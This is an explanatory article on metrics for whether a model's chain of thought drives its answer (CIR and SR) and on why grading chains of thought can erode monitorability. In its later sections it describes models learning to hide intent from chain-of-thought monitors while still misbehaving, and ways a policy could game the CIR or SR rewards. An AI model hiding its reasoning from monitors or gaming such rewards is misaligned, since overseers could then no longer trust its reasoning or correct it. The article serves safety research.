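JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two yes-or-no probabilities is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½·[ H(p) + H(q) ]

where H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Its maximum is 1 with logarithms to base 2.

Suppose the model writes response A. If forced to answer, it gives 8 a probability of 0.2 during the first half of the text and 0.95 after that. Each position in the first half contributes 0.48 and the rest contribute nothing, so CIR is 0.24. A model that gave 8 a probability of 0.9 from the start would have a CIR below 0.01.

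Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) uses a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the reader. The researchers delete the final answer from the chain wherever it appears, which leaves a text t′. The reader then works out an answer twice, once with the question q and once without it:

SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise

With the 8 removed, response A still contains 16 / 2, so the reader should get 8 both times and SR is 1. Response E also scores 1, because 4 + 4 equals 8 regardless of where the fours came from. "Add the two lots of dimes and halve the total" scores 0, because the reader needs the question to know how many dimes there are.

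Yu and colleagues call SR permissive, because a chain can pass without containing every necessary step. As printed, the formula would even give 1 if the reader found no answer either time. SR can also be too strict when a sound chain relies on numbers that appear only in the question, as in the last example. The choice of reader seems to matter little, since replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same scores (correlation 0.97).

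### After correctness-only training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check. They used GRPO with a correctness-only reward. The tasks include rotating a matrix, counting the 1s in a binary number and solving a 4-by-4 sudoku. They favored tasks that the model could sometimes solve before this training, and used 20,000 examples of each task.

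CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The experiment shows that correctness-only rewards can't be relied on to connect the reasoning to the answer, but not that they generally detach the two, since neither measure fell on a majority of tasks.

CIR and SR tended to stay low on tasks where they were low before training (the rank correlations between initial and final values were 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks.

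A low CIR doesn't always mean the model ignored its reasoning. In the example above, if the probability of 8 had jumped from 0.2 to 0.95 after the first tenth of the chain and the model had spent the rest checking its work, CIR would be only about 0.05. But the chains on many tasks with a low CIR were short and vague. On one matrix task, accuracy improved while the chain shrank to a general plan without any intermediate matrices. By the end of training on a number puzzle called futoshiki, another model, Llama 3.2-3B, was writing the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here", as its chain of thought.

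Results also varied with model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, SR generally rose during training, though CIR stayed near zero on some tasks.

### Did the model need to write anything down?

One explanation is that the model could do these tasks without written steps. Yu and colleagues tested this by training the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, final accuracy was about 5 points lower after training with reasoning than after training without it. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, it was 18 points higher after training with reasoning.

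Low CIR on the first group is therefore unsurprising. If the model can work out the answer internally, a correctness-only reward provides no incentive to use the text as well. The result is weak evidence about harder problems, where the model may need the written steps to keep track of intermediate results. When Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the hardest level of MATH, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. These increases came with a 45-point gain in accuracy, so the 50-point threshold from the puzzles isn't a general rule.

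However, the low scores aren't fully explained by the tasks being too easy to need reasoning. The researchers picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to zero. Correctness-only training reached only about 30% accuracy on these. The model could get that far without using its reasoning, but it did much better after it had seen how to write out the steps. Training seems to have reinforced a shortcut that was available from the start, and useful chains were probably too rare in the model's samples for training to reinforce them.

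### Two ways to raise both measures

Yu and colleagues first tried supervised training. They asked o3-mini, a stronger model, to solve examples of the eight tasks step by step, as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on this reasoning, without the final answers, and then ran the same correctness-only training as before. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | CIR | SR |
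|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose to roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. The rise in SR was partly expected, because the instructions to o3-mini required steps that a verifier could follow to the same answer. The rise in CIR is more informative, because nothing in the fine-tuning rewarded the model for depending on its chain of thought, and the rise persisted through training that rewarded only the final answer. The examples also introduced methods from a stronger model, so the accuracy gain doesn't come only from better use of the chain.

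The second remedy needs no worked examples. It adds one of the two measures to the correctness reward:

R = correctness + α·SR

or

R = correctness + β·CIR

The researchers estimated CIR from ten cuts per chain, instead of one at every token, to save computation. Weights of α = 1 and β = 1 gave the best balance. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed close to what correctness-only training achieved. Three more runs with β = 0.8 also ended with similar accuracy, although the correctness-only policy improved faster early on.

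With α at 1, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning gets the same reward as a right answer with insufficient reasoning. A policy could also raise SR by copying the question into its chain of thought. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version of SR that removes paraphrases of the question before the reader sees the text, and the gains remained.

A policy could exploit CIR in a different way, by writing down an arbitrary number and then giving it as the answer. This would score highly because the answer depends entirely on the text. The correctness reward discourages this only if the policy has a reasonable chance of answering correctly by other means.

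### Specific steps can still be wrong

The published examples show why CIR and SR can't be used as measures of validity. In one task, the model has to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The policy trained with the CIR reward wrote two lists of about twenty numbers each, without showing how it derived them, and concluded that the answer was 557, which is more swaps than a string of that length could need. The policy trained with the SR reward calculated that both possible patterns needed 10 swaps, then answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

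Both chains contain more specific steps than the correctness-only policy's chain, which only describes what it would check. A language-model judge found more concrete steps and calculations after training with either added reward, but it didn't assess whether those steps were correct.

The MATH experiment includes an even clearer case. The problem is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After correctness-only training, the model instead described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5, but two of its corners lie outside the region. Yu and colleagues present the longer chains from this run as clearer and more detailed, and a reader could recover 4.5 from this one, but the reasoning behind the right answer is flawed, as in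 response E.

A reward for CIR or SR would therefore have to be combined with a reward for valid steps. Even high scores on all three wouldn't prove that the chain fully explains how the model reached its answer, because the model could rely on its written steps and also on something it didn't mention.

### The case against scoring the chain of thought

A more basic objection is that rewarding the text at all can make it less true to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a policy recalls the answer to Sam's problem and writes, "I remember this one, the answer is 8." The chain is truthful, but a process reward model or a rubric would give it a low score and Response A a high one. Training would then make the text more valid by teaching the policy to write A, even though the policy would still be relying on its memory.

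Whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer matters when developers read chains of thought as evidence, for example to find out whether a policy is exploiting a faulty checker. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave if trainers apply strong supervision directly to the chain of thought.

OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training, published on September 29, 2026, apply this to reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

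About forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, shared this concern in a July 2025 position paper, calling monitorability a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety (TNW, 2026). DeepSeek did reward R1's chain of thought directly, but only for staying in one language, not for its content.

Developers have also struggled to keep graders from seeing the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that graders had seen chains of thought in some of its training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. At Anthropic, an error exposed about 8% of chains to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating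 inadequate processes* notes that an earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains.

OpenAI found no easily measurable effect of the exposure on its graders' rewards, and its monitorability score stayed fairly constant. The reviewer at Redwood, an AI safety research organization, considers this moderately strong evidence that the accident did little harm, but describes damage that these tests could miss. If 0.1% of the affected chains mentioned a harmful goal and the grader penalized only those, it would penalize 15 responses in a million. The policy might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, and the overall monitorability score would hardly change.

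The objection applies most directly to SR, which depends on a reader's response to the text. CIR is computed from the policy's own probabilities, without a grader. Rewarding CIR still puts pressure on the chain, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether this training made their policies' chains more or less likely to reveal shortcuts or bad intentions.

### Solutions for readers and private working

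One possible answer is to have the model work on the problem privately and then write a solution for a reader, with trainers grading only the solution. In the example, the model could write "I remember the answer is 8, so I'll write out a derivation" in its private working, then give response A as the solution. The grader would give A a high score without seeing the admission, so the model would have no direct incentive to remove it.

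Under GRPO, a high score for the solution also reinforces the private working that came before it, even if the grader never sees that working. Hiding the working stops its appearance from affecting the reward. The working can still gain reward by leading to better solutions, which encourages the model to use it.

DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that grading a text written for a judge can produce rigorous proofs, but those results concern the quality of the proofs and not how informative the model's other reasoning remained. The evidence that the two texts can stay separate is mostly indirect:

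- OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its frontier models didn't appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor.
- The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, from March 2026, describes tests in which models had to follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most of the more than 13 models succeeded less than 10% of the time, while they followed such instructions in their final output 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. Training with correctness rewards made models much worse at controlling their chains.

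The second result suggests that a model can control its solution without being able to control its reasoning in the same way. That was true of most models in early 2026 but is no longer true of the strongest. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's figures for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens: GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These tests measure whether a model can change its reasoning when told to, not whether grading its solutions would change its reasoning during training.

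Redwood's review cites evidence that reinforcement learning on outputs sometimes affects the chain of thought too, which is plausible because the same parameters produce both. The reviewer thinks this effect could well matter more for monitorability than the small amount of accidental chain-of-thought grading at OpenAI. A direct test would train copies of one policy with no grading of the text, with grading of the solution only, and with grading of everything, then compare how much each copy's private chain of thought reveals about where its answer came from.

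Even without spillover, separating the private working from the graded solution makes only the solution more valid and easier to follow. Whether the private working reflects how the model reached its answer still depends on whether the model needs it, as in the ReasoningGym experiments. Sometimes there may be no private working to read. OpenAI found only tool calls, with no chain of thought, in some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks at its highest reasoning settings.
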